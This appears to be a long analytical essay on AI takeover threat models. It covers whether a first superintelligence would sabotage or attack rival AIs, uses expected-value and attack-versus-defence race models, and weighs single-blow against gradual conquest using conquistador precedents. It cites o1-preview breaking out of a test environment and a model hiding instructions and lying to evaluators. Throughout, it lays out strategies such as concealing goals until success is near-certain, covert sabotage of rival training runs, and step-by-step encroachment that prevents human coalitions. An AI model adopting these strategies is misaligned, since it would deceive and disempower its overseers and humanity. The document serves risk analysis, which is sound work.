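Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank defeating a rival far above leaving it alone, and leaving it alone above a failed attack. Victory removes an agent that might otherwise interfere indefinitely. An AI that leaves its rival alone is free to do other things, but the rival may overtake it and attack. A failed attack uses up resources and may lead to retaliation or an end to trade. If failing were no worse than never having tried, any chance of success would be enough to justify an attack.

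The table shows how the threshold moves when one value changes. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Situation | V | N | F | Attack if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 37.5% |
| The rival would retaliate after a failed attack | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Peace includes valuable trade, which a failed attack would end | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 62.5% |
| The AI's goal is modest and nearly secure already | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 94% |
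| The AI sees a 40% chance that the rival will destroy it later | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.5% |

Fear of a later attack greatly lowers the threshold for attacking. An AI that would have been content with half the world may strike because it doubts it will be allowed to keep its half. Its rival can reason the same way, so two AIs that both prefer peace might each have a reason to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that we should almost always expect the first AI to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The more confident the AI is of winning, the larger that penalty must be to deter it. In one of their illustrations, the rival is months behind and an attack takes days, so the first AI puts its chance of winning at 92% or more. At 92%, it would hold back only if it stood to lose at least 11.5 times as much by failing as it stood to gain by winning. Retaliation and lost trade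 therefore matter most when the outcome is in doubt.

The gains from trade may also not be enough to make the first AI tolerate a rival. Comparative advantage implies that a more productive party can gain by trading with a less productive one. MIRI argues that this does not protect the weaker party when the stronger one would gain more by overpowering it, and gives the example of horses after the invention of the car. A rival superintelligence might have much more to offer than humans do, so trade could protect it even if it did not protect us. But that would happen only if the first AI valued what the rival produced more than what it could make itself with the rival's resources.

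### Preventing a rival and attacking one

Most of these deterrents require the rival to exist. An AI still under construction cannot retaliate or refuse to trade, and whoever wants to stop it only has to deal with the people building it.

An AI has especially little to lose from secret interference. If it tries to corrupt another company's training run, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and a failed attempt would look like an ordinary fault, then failing loses it almost nothing beyond the effort. If F is 0.45 and the other values stay as they were in the starting case, the threshold falls to about 9%. An AI that would never start a war with an equal might therefore still sabotage a rival's training run.

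If an open attack on a data centre failed, governments would know the AI was hostile and might shut it down. F would then be very low, particularly for an AI that still depended on people for electricity and chips. The instrumental argument therefore gives more reason to expect early, hidden interference than open war.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model suits a conflict between AI and humanity. The model depends on how far one AI trails another, which has no obvious equivalent for humans, and they think disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. The threshold still applies, since it requires only an estimate of the chance of success, but that estimate would have to come from another source.

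An AI would also have to stop rival projects repeatedly. If it had a 99% chance of stopping any given project and people made a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 63%. An AI that wanted lasting safety would therefore do better to control the things every project needs, such as advanced chips and large data centres, than to sabotage projects one at a time. If it did this reliably, it would have much of a singleton's security, even if governments still controlled taxes and borders.

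### Goals that are easy to satisfy

The instrumental argument is clearest for an AI that always wants more. If an AI wanted only a little, N would be close to V and it would gain hardly anything from a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building systems with bounded utility functions, so that beyond some point further success adds no value. They think this would make a single winner less likely and might also reduce the chance of building power-seeking AI.

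Bostrom argues that an AI with a small goal may not behave modestly. He imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less than the last, but the AI would never have a reason to stop if checking used up nothing it cared about and no other action had a higher expected value.

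The same AI might think that a new superintelligence could one day melt its paperclips. If its goal is satiable and it is already 99.9% sure of reaching it, it would be foolish to start a war that it might lose. But it would still have a slight reason to stop the rival from being built if doing so were safe and took no effort, and its satiable goal would give it little reason not to.

This conclusion depends on the AI being a maximiser, for which even tiny differences in probability matter. A satisficer would stop once an outcome was good enough, and might ignore the remaining risk. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), answers that this disposition would not be stable, because building a maximiser to do its work would also count as good enough. A satisficer might therefore build one or rewrite itself as one. The argument shows that a satisficer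 would have no reason to avoid this, but not why it would choose this over the many other options that are also good enough.

Yudkowsky's simpler argument is that companies would not stop at an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The more an AI persists with hard problems, the more useful it is as a product, and if one company were content with an easygoing AI, its competitors would not be. This argument is plausible, but it concerns which AIs will eventually exist and leaves open whether the first superintelligence will want to stop the others. If the first is easygoing and later ones are not, several may exist at once.

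The AI in the woods may even have a reason to intervene. An ambitious successor might want all the sunlight, including the little that falls on the first AI's solar panel. If the first AI could foresee this and cared enough about its panel, it would have the same reason to stop the successor from being built as an AI that wanted everything would. But it would need the means to do so, and it might not have acquired them in the woods.

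### Impatience

An AI that discounts the future gives less weight to a benefit the longer it has to wait for it. This weakens its reason to stop rivals, because the drawbacks of stopping one come now and most of the benefit comes later.

Suppose an AI has the whole world's output but will lose half of it to a rival starting in two years, unless it uses one year's output now to stop the rival from being built. If the AI values each year's output 1% less than the previous year's, keeping that half is worth about 49 years of output to it now, so it would stop the rival. If it values each year's output half as much as the previous year's, keeping that half is worth only a quarter of a year's output, so it would let the rival be built.

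Bostrom argues that a high discount rate would not stop an AI from expanding into space, because it reduces the present value of the resources spent on a probe launched in the distant future by the same factor as the value of what the probe will collect. That reasoning works when the AI spends the resources shortly before it benefits. It doesn't apply to a rival that must be stopped years before it would do any harm, but an impatient AI would still have reason to act against a rival that was about to take something from it.

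An impatient AI could still be dangerous to people. In his reply to Soares, Christiano mentions high discount rates as one reason an AI might kill humans, since it might be unwilling to delay colonising space for their sake.

### Expecting a fair bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two AIs could often do better by dividing the resources in advance. If the first AI expected a fair and lasting division, N would rise and it might let the second exist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it would expect such a division. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight when each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or when neither can trust the other to keep a deal. A weaker AI that made concessions couldn't be sure that the stronger one wouldn't attack later, especially if the stronger one's chance of winning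 kept growing.

Bostrom suggests that an agent able to change its own goals, and to let others verify the change, might make keeping its promises a final goal. The two AIs could then trust each other for as long as the verification was reliable.

But the first AI couldn't bargain with a rival that doesn't exist yet. It would have to negotiate with people instead, perhaps offering them medicine and wealth if they agreed not to build another superintelligence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects bargaining between AI and humanity to be especially prone to the two failures that Fearon described. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and the two sides analyse information differently. The AI would also have to judge whether every government and company would keep the agreement for decades. If it expected one to cheat eventually, it might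 prefer to enforce the ban itself.

### Not knowing who is first

A superintelligence may not know whether it is the first. A government could have a more capable system in a secret laboratory, or another company's AI might be hiding what it can do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that this uncertainty makes attacking less attractive, because the AI is less confident of winning and has more need of a defence in case somebody else is already preparing to attack. If it attacks while it is behind, the leader may disable it before it can finish.

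Suppose an AI would have a 92% chance of winning if it were ahead and a 10% chance if it were behind. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its overall chance is 51%. If trying and failing is worth 0 instead of 0.2, the chance of winning it needs to justify trying rises from 37.5% to 50%. The decision would be easy for an AI that knew it was ahead, but for this one it is almost a toss-up, and building a defence may be the better option.

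An attacker must beat every competitor to end up alone, so each additional competitor lowers its chance of success. If it has a 90% chance against each and the contests are independent, it has a 59% chance of beating all five of five competitors and a 35% chance of beating all ten of ten. The 35% chance is below the threshold in the starting case. The contests would probably not be independent, since one good method of attack might work against every competitor. Having many rivals therefore offers less protection if they all run on similar software.

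Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that if an AI is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways nobody fully understood. He wrote that such an AI might even suspect it is in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and act accordingly.

Uncertainty about being first is probably the strongest of these reasons for an AI to avoid a conspicuous attack. It is a weaker reason to avoid quietly preventing rivals, because interfering with a project that is far from finished carries little risk of meeting a superior opponent. But even quiet interference might reveal the AI to a hidden rival watching the same project.

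### How much can today's models tell us?

Yudkowsky's main empirical example is a 2024 security test that did not involve a rival. OpenAI asked o1-preview, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, to break into a program and retrieve a secret text. A bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the system running the test, and used that access to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. According to OpenAI, the test environment remained secure.

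Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training on hard problems teaches a model to get around any kind of obstacle. The episode does support the claim that training can make a model persistent, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would stop rivals from being built. The model was pursuing its assigned target within a single exercise, and working around a broken program is very different from deciding that another AI should never exist. A stronger test would give a model a long-term goal and a chance to interfere with the training of its competitor or replacement, then compare cases where the other model shared its goal with cases where it didn't. If the instrumental argument applied, the model would interfere more often when the goals differed.

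Even that test would have limits. MIRI argues that situations where an AI has a real chance of taking over differ fundamentally from those where it doesn't, and that even a fairly unintelligent agent can work out that it should behave well until its chance comes. MIRI also cites an experiment, published in January 2024 by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model given secret instructions in training kept them hidden during evaluations and reasoned, though incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators.

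So when a current model leaves its rivals alone, that is weak evidence about how a superintelligence able to get rid of them would behave. Sabotage would be stronger evidence, since a model trying to seem harmless has no motive to fake it. But a language model may also sabotage a rival because the test resembles a story in which an AI would do so, and experimenters would need to rule that out before treating the sabotage as a sign of a lasting goal.

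## Would control be taken in one blow or piece by piece?

An AI with a reason and the means to stop its rivals could disable everyone who might resist at roughly the same moment. Or it could spend months or years gathering allies, territory and infrastructure, and making people depend on it, until resistance was no longer worth attempting. Most accounts of sudden takeover describe a single blow, but most of the historical examples people cite are conquests that took years.

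### The case for a single blow

The best-known account of a single blow comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, a misaligned AI would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly and hide its real goals until it was nearly certain of winning once it acted openly. In the essay's example, microscopic machines copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and all act at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do, so doubts about that technology don't refute his argument. He thinks such a system could kill everyone on Earth within the same second.

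A single blow may follow a long period of preparation. *Superintelligence 8* outlines a scenario from Bostrom's book in which the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control before it acts openly. The takeover could still come in one blow after years of preparation, provided that nobody noticed and the open conflict was short.

Surprise matters because people can form a coalition only against a threat they have recognised. Christiano, in his contribution to KatjaGrace's post, expects coalitions to share a new technology even in wartime, when sharing might help the enemy, until at most a handful of factions remain. A small group with a technological lead would then face opponents who had pooled their knowledge. But pooling takes time, since governments have to agree that there is a threat, who is behind it and who will pay to fight it.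 An AI that could defeat any one country but not all of them together might win if it attacked them all on the same day, but attacking one a month could give the others time to unite and defeat it.

Many advantages in a conflict also disappear once somebody uses them. If an AI exploited a hidden fault in one country's air-defence software, engineers would immediately start repairing it in every country that used the same software. An AI with a stock of such secrets would do better to use them all at once.

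### What the blow would cost

An AI that tried to take control in one blow could not rehearse the whole plan. Yudkowsky's central worry about alignment is that humanity has to succeed on its "first critical try", because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again. The AI would have a first critical try of its own. It could simulate the plan and test parts of it, but it couldn't observe how eight billion people and their governments respond until the attack had begun. If the attack failed halfway, everyone would know the AI was hostile, and it could no longer pretend otherwise.

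MIRI's edition of the list also argues that people who wanted an AI to destroy all the world's advanced chips would not get a thousand failed tries, because others would notice. The same is true of an AI attacking humanity, although Yudkowsky also thinks a much smarter mind could learn enough from far less evidence than we would need.

Yudkowsky's AI would reduce this risk by waiting. It would have a real option to destroy humanity only when it was clear about the relevant facts and thought it was unlikely to learn anything in another month of growing stronger that would change its plan. An AI that kept to this rule would seldom attack and fail. But an AI whose developers were about to replace it might lose its chance by waiting, so it might accept much worse odds, as the threshold in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model implies.

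The AI might also still need people to keep its mines and chip factories running, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post relays the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a much smaller human population could not create the infrastructure behind computers.

*AGI Ruin* argues that a sufficiently capable AI with even a modest channel for influencing the world would have little difficulty gaining overpowering abilities independent of human infrastructure. This may be the most demanding assumption in the case for a single blow. If new technology let the AI build its own industry quickly and secretly, it could attack almost at once. If it had to rely on ordinary factories and robots, it would first need years of visible construction, which would look much like gradual conquest.

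An AI could keep its workforce by disarming people instead of killing them. But it would have to get hundreds of millions of frightened people to go back to work, so it would need something like a government from the first day.

### The case for going step by step

An AI that takes control gradually never risks everything at once. It can learn from each step and can often withdraw from one that goes badly.

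A common tactic is the fait accompli, in which one side makes a change before others can object, and they would lose more by reversing it than by accepting it. Suppose that fighting the AI would cost a country 10 units of wealth and that each of the AI's encroachments costs it 3. No single encroachment is worth a fight. After four, the country has lost 12, more than the fight would have cost, and by then the AI may have grown strong enough that fighting would cost 20. A country that foresaw all four would resist the first. The tactic therefore works only if the victims don't expect further steps, or if each of them hopes that somebody else will fight.

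People can become dependent on an AI without feeling that anyone has attacked them. If a government lets an AI run its electricity grid for a year, it can probably switch back with some disruption. After ten years, the engineers who knew how to run the grid may have retired. A useful business can also drift far from its original role. The British East India Company began by trading and came to have its own army, collect taxes and govern much of India.

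An AI that takes control gradually can also keep its opponents from combining their strength against it. One of KatjaGrace's commenters uses the Italian mafia as a model, since it runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts coordination among the officers it does not control. An AI could similarly keep two governments so suspicious of each other that neither would tell the other about the intrusions it had found.

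IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that writers on AI risk have emphasised swift attacks and overlooked the value of patience to a digital agent that doesn't die. Such an agent could plan over periods that no human strategist would consider, and might prefer to act with restraint and in secret. This argument leaves out competition from other AIs. *AGI Ruin* estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. That figure is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, an AI that did nothing for thirty years would end up with many equals. It could safely wait that long only if it was already stopping other projects.

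*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes the same trade-off for competing groups of AIs. A group that waits is more likely to win a full-scale conflict, but another group may strike first and take the resources that are easiest to seize. Suppose a group has a 60% chance of winning today and would have an 80% chance in a year. If being overtaken is as bad as losing, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken during the year is below 25%, since 75% of 80% is 60%. According to the essay, support from human allies might lead a group to move earlier. AIs that needed human cooperation might also use terror to get it, as Cortés did, whereas an AI that could easily overpower us would not need to.

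The main danger to an agent that takes control gradually is exposure. A purchase, a favour or a small intrusion may look innocent until somebody compares it with earlier ones. Human allies increase the risk because any of them can tell others what they know.

### Ten small steps or one large one

Suppose that gradual conquest takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the outcome of each step doesn't affect the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Gradual conquest would then be no more likely to succeed than a single blow with a 60% chance, although each small step looks much safer. People can easily overestimate the chance of a gradual takeover because every step seems easy and they forget to multiply the probabilities.

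However, the steps of a conquest are unlikely to be independent. Each success may bring money, allies and experience that make the next step easier, or it may alert people who then make the next step harder. The outcome depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent, 95% each | 60% |
| The first has a 5% chance of failure, and each success halves the chance of failure at the next | 90% |
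| The first has a 95% chance of success, and each success lowers the next step's chance by 2 percentage points | 22% |
| Independent, 95% each, but the AI can retry any failed step once | 97.5% |

The last row shows the value of being able to recover from a failed step. An AI that fails to win over an official can often try another one, but not if the official takes proof of the whole plan to the police. Its chances therefore depend more on how often a failure exposes it than on how often its steps fail.

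Even a single blow would involve many steps. If the AI had to disable fifty targets on the same day, with an independent 99% chance at each, its chance of disabling them all would be about 60%. It could not learn from a failure at one target before attacking the others. But if the same trick would work on either all fifty or none, the overall chance could be close to 99%.

We therefore can't determine from arithmetic which route is better. That depends largely on whether success strengthens a conqueror faster than it unites everyone else against them, and there is some historical evidence on this.

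### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small European forces that quickly took control of much larger societies or their trade. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. On the way to the capital, Tenochtitlán, he won allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. Once inside the city, he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. Then the inhabitants rebelled and besieged the Spanish. In the summer of 1520 the emperor died and Cortés's men fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

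Cortés recovered because the city of Tlaxcala, which had been thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs, took him in. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, the siege lasted three months.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with even fewer men, only 168. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one but was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the emperor Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear from the Spanish. Pizarro, who had promised to come in peace, ambushed and captured him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and executed him in 1533. The Spanish then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies.

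Pizarro and his successors governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish also fought a civil war among themselves. They did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king devise a different kind of plan, which was to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. Afonso had largely succeeded by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He too relied on local allies.

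The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru combined a sudden blow with gradual conquest. In each empire the Spanish seized the emperor, which worked partly because his followers did not know what they were willing to do. This gave them only a foothold, which Cortés lost within months. Local allies then did most of the fighting, and in the final assault on Tenochtitlán they outnumbered the Spanish by at least 80 to one.

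Cortés's success also suggests that a conqueror can win even after people learn his aims. After 1520 nobody in central Mexico could have thought he was harmless. Some city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlán, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined him and later changed sides, but enough of them hated the Aztecs more than they feared the Spanish to give him the allies he needed. Similarly, if an AI's plan came to light, some governments might still prefer working with it to losing to their neighbours.

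Kokotajlo thinks these victories depended on skill in strategy and diplomacy as well as technology. The Spanish and Portuguese had gained that skill through earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left.

If this is right, better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough for an AI to take control, without extraordinary new weapons. A modest edge over other AIs that people still controlled might also be enough. The AI could use the people who obeyed it to put down rebellions by those who did not.

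### Disease and other objections

Matthew Barnett objected that smallpox and other European diseases, to which the inhabitants had no immunity, did far more to destroy the two American empires than Spanish skill did. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, because people there had resistance to the same diseases. But malaria also kept Europeans out of Africa, which weakens the comparison. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán, where smallpox killed thousands in 1521, about equally to disease and to military resources and strategy.

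Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He argued that Afonso had no help from disease, that Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox struck, and that the Aztecs and Incas would still have far outnumbered the Spanish after losing 90% of their people. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power to resist falls by much more than 90%.

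This reply has some force in Peru, where the epidemic killed the previous emperor and his heir and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It has less in Mexico, where the alliances came before the epidemic. Afonso's campaign is the best evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic, but he took ports and never tried to govern the empires behind them.

Another objection is that the Spanish had a larger technological lead than Kokotajlo allows, because horses, steel weapons and disciplined infantry had long been used in Europe and Asia but were unknown in the Americas.

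The Aztecs and Incas were also unusually ignorant of their attackers. Pizarro captured Atahualpa with much the same trick Cortés had used thirteen years earlier, and Atahualpa apparently had not heard of it. Japan was better prepared when an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force it to open its ports. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government, the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors, and the country modernised without being conquered. The Americans may also have wanted less than the Spanish did.

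Governments today would hear of an attack on another country within minutes, which makes them more like Japan than the Incas. But they have no experience of a much more intelligent opponent, and news of the first attack would not help them if the others came in the same hour. The conquistadors' victories are therefore better evidence that a small force can defeat a much larger society with help from its own members than that one agent could defeat every society at once.

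### What each route leaves behind

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* sorts the decisive strategic advantages that AIs might have over humanity by whether the AIs would need to cooperate. The advantage is unilateral if one AI agent could take over without any other's cooperation. It depends on coordination if a group of AIs could succeed only by acting together. Only a unilateral advantage would let a single blow produce a singleton directly. If several AIs had to cooperate, they would still have to fight one another or divide what they had won afterward.

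A successful blow by one AI might not make it a ruler straight away. It would quickly have the first of Bostrom's two powers, because nobody left could threaten it. The second, control over the major features of its domain, requires allocating land, repairing power lines and moving goods. If the attack killed everyone, the AI would need enough machines to do this work. If it left millions of survivors in places the AI had cut off but did not occupy, humanity would have lost control of its future, but nobody would be governing the survivors.

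A gradual conqueror tends to gain the two powers in the opposite order. The Spanish were already collecting wealth and giving orders through local rulers while they were still putting down revolts. According to Macmillan, after Tenochtitlán fell, Cortés had his soldiers build a new capital and asserted Spanish authority over the peoples who had fought beside him. One of KatjaGrace's commenters notes that these allies had joined him in the mistaken belief that they would keep their advantage after the victory. An AI that conquered this way would have officials, police and a working economy before the last resistance ended.

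It would also have powerful subordinates. Cortés became perhaps the richest man in the New World, and Christianity Today reports that the Spanish crown reduced his power because of his wealth and popularity. World History Encyclopedia notes that local government and permanent settlers had replaced the conquistadors by the middle of the sixteenth century, so the men who won the empires did not end up ruling them. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another, but such a conquest would end with several rulers.

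A combination of the two routes seems more likely than either alone. An AI could gradually acquire factories, robots and allies while it still needed people, then strike suddenly once it no longer did, before its allies could claim their share. The gradual stage would give it the means to run the world, and the strike would remove the people who could still take those means away. But if the gradual stage went well enough, the AI might never need to strike, and could leave existing governments in place while it made the important decisions.

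## Could the first superintelligence win before a second could defend itself?

Whether an AI strikes suddenly or advances step by step, it can end up in sole control only if it finishes before a rival can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their model of this race the Lag-Attack-Defense model. In it, the first AI prepares an attack while the second prepares a defence, and the outcome depends on which is ready sooner.

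The paper seems to have remained a draft. It came out on 23 May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* (2023), a news page for the programme that supported the work. The Center's profile of one of the paper's two authors, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, lists a journal for another paper he wrote with Goldstein but none for this one, though the profile may be out of date.

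### Deriving the condition for victory

The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals on its own and could plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
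- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Under the definition of "takeoff" used here, an AI could complete takeoff before becoming superintelligent. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a target that has no defence in place.

Count the days from the start of the first AI's takeoff. The first AI can attack on day TT + AT. The second AI starts its takeoff on day LT, finishes it on day LT + TT, and has its defence ready on day LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore wins if

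TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 20 days, the lag is 10 days and a defence takes 15 days. The attack comes 20 days after the first AI's takeoff ends and the defence would be ready after 25 days, so the first AI wins. If a defence took only 5 days, the second AI would be safe after 15. The second AI has to build its defence faster than its rival builds an attack, because it also has to make up the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this biases the model towards offence.

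The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions. There are only two AIs, and each knows which of them is first. The first can attack but not defend, the second can defend but not attack, and both act as soon as they can. A finished defence always works and an unfinished one always fails. Neither AI sees what the other has chosen, they clash only once, and they cannot bargain. Later versions drop the first four assumptions, which concern the number of AIs, their knowledge of which is first, their roles and their automatic behaviour.

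### Why the speed of takeoff might matter after all

Takeoff time cancels only because the model gives both AIs the same one. If the first AI needs TT₁ and the second needs TT₂, the condition becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁)

Suppose the first AI starts its takeoff 60 days before the second but takes 120 days to complete it, while the second takes 50. The second then finishes 10 days before the first. This could happen if the second project learned from the first or had more computing power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention another possible cause, an "alignment tax", which is the capability a project gives up to build an AI whose goals match ours. If the careful project starts first and gives up capability this way, a careless one may overtake it.

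The model also conflicts with Bostrom's account, in which the shape of the takeoff matters because a leader who speeds up late pulls further ahead. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, two AIs on identical paths stay the same number of days apart whatever the shape of the path, and only that gap affects who wins. This implies that a defence ready an hour before the attack would hold even against an attacker a thousand times more capable, which is hard to believe.

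Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this all-or-nothing rule with one from the economics of conflict, in which the chance of winning depends on what each side spends. If C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower put into the fight, the leader's chance could be

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where a larger m gives a greater reward for being ahead. With m equal to 2, a leader with 1.26 times its rival's computing power wins 61% of the time, and one with twice as much wins 80% of the time. On Bostrom's faster growth curve, a project six months ahead goes from about the lower ratio to more than the higher one in the year after crossover. The shape of the takeoff then matters a great deal, and the leader may do better to wait than to attack at once.

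Another rule bases the chance of winning on the difference between C₁ and C₂ instead of their ratio. Under one version of it, a leader with 1.26 units against 1 wins 56% of the time, and after both sides have doubled three times it wins 89% of the time. Ordinary exponential growth would then make a small lead decisive. Nobody knows which rule would fit a fight between superintelligent systems.

### Two numerical cases

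Nobody knows the exact times either, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a random quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The first AI wins if the margin, LT + DT − AT, is greater than zero. The mean of this margin is the mean of LT plus the mean of DT minus the mean of AT. If the three times are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances.

In one case, the lag averages 60 with a standard deviation of 3, attack time averages 6 and defence time averages 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The paper doesn't give a unit, but days are a natural choice. The mean margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days, and its standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. The first AI would lose only if the margin fell 17 standard deviations below its mean, so its chance of winning is practically 1.

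In the other case, the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. The mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The first AI wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

The very small standard deviations make these results look more certain than they should. Few people could honestly claim to know the lag between two future superintelligences to within a few days. If the standard deviations in the second case were 7 days for the lag and 10 days for the attack, the first AI's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 16%.

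The assumption that the three times are independent is also doubtful, because something that made all research faster would probably shorten all of them. If it shortened them by the same factor, the winner would not change, because scaling every term equally does not affect whether the inequality holds.

### Which is likely to be longest?

Someone who cannot estimate the three times may still be able to rank them, and the ranking can be enough to predict the outcome. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the first AI wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than an attack, the first AI completes its attack before the second has finished its takeoff. The outcome is in doubt only if an attack takes longer than both the lag and a defence.

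Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and defence to be about twice as fast as attack.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
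| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The first four rows add up to 92%. This is the first AI's minimum chance of winning, since it might also win in the last two. Someone who had no idea of the order and gave all six rows the same probability would still get a chance of at least two in three. The model therefore favours the first AI even without evidence about the actual times.

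Almost all of the 92% comes from the two rows with the longest lags. In those rows, the second AI is still in takeoff when the attack comes, as it would be if the attack came 6 days after the first AI's takeoff and the lag were 60 days. Its own ability to defend itself is therefore irrelevant, and its protection depends on the company or government building it. The model leaves out that company or government, which could have been strengthening its security for years.

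### Is attack really faster than defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence may well take longer than attack, and that the lag between the first and second superintelligence may well be longer than an attack too. They base the comparison of attack and defence on cybersecurity research. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, whereas the defender has to repair nearly all of them.

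Suppose a system has ten flaws that are equally hard to find, and each side finds one at random. The defender is safe only if both find the same one, which has a 10% chance. If each side finds five, the chance that the defender has repaired every flaw the attacker found is only 0.4%. If each finds nine, the chance returns to 10%, and if each finds all ten, the defender is safe. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, and helps the defender much only when few flaws remain undiscovered. The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have described a similar shift towards defence at high levels of investment.

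Some real flaws are easier to find than others, and two similar AIs might well find the same easy ones first, which would help the defender. An AI that could copy itself to thousands of computers might also become very hard to destroy within hours. And the attack has to disable its target for good, which takes much more than breaking into a computer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves cite work by Rebecca Slayton that is more sceptical that offence has the advantage in cyberspace.

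People could also change these times in advance. If developers found and repaired flaws before their AI began its takeoff, it would need less time to defend itself. Restricting access to computing power and other resources would slow both attack and defence but might leave the lag unchanged. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the first AI wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the second AI is safe after 126. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such measures to be expensive and their effect to be uncertain.

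### When the second AI can choose

In the richer versions of the model, each AI decides what to do by comparing expected values. The first AI strikes or holds back according to the threshold given earlier. The first AI also wins if the second never builds a defence, however slow the attack is.

The second AI has a strong reason to build a defence even if the defence probably won't be ready in time. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack, and a 10% chance that its defence would be ready in time if one came. Building the defence raises its chance of survival by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile unless it uses up more than 5% of everything the AI stands to lose. An AI that sees no danger doesn't have this reason, so an attacker gains a lot by staying hidden.

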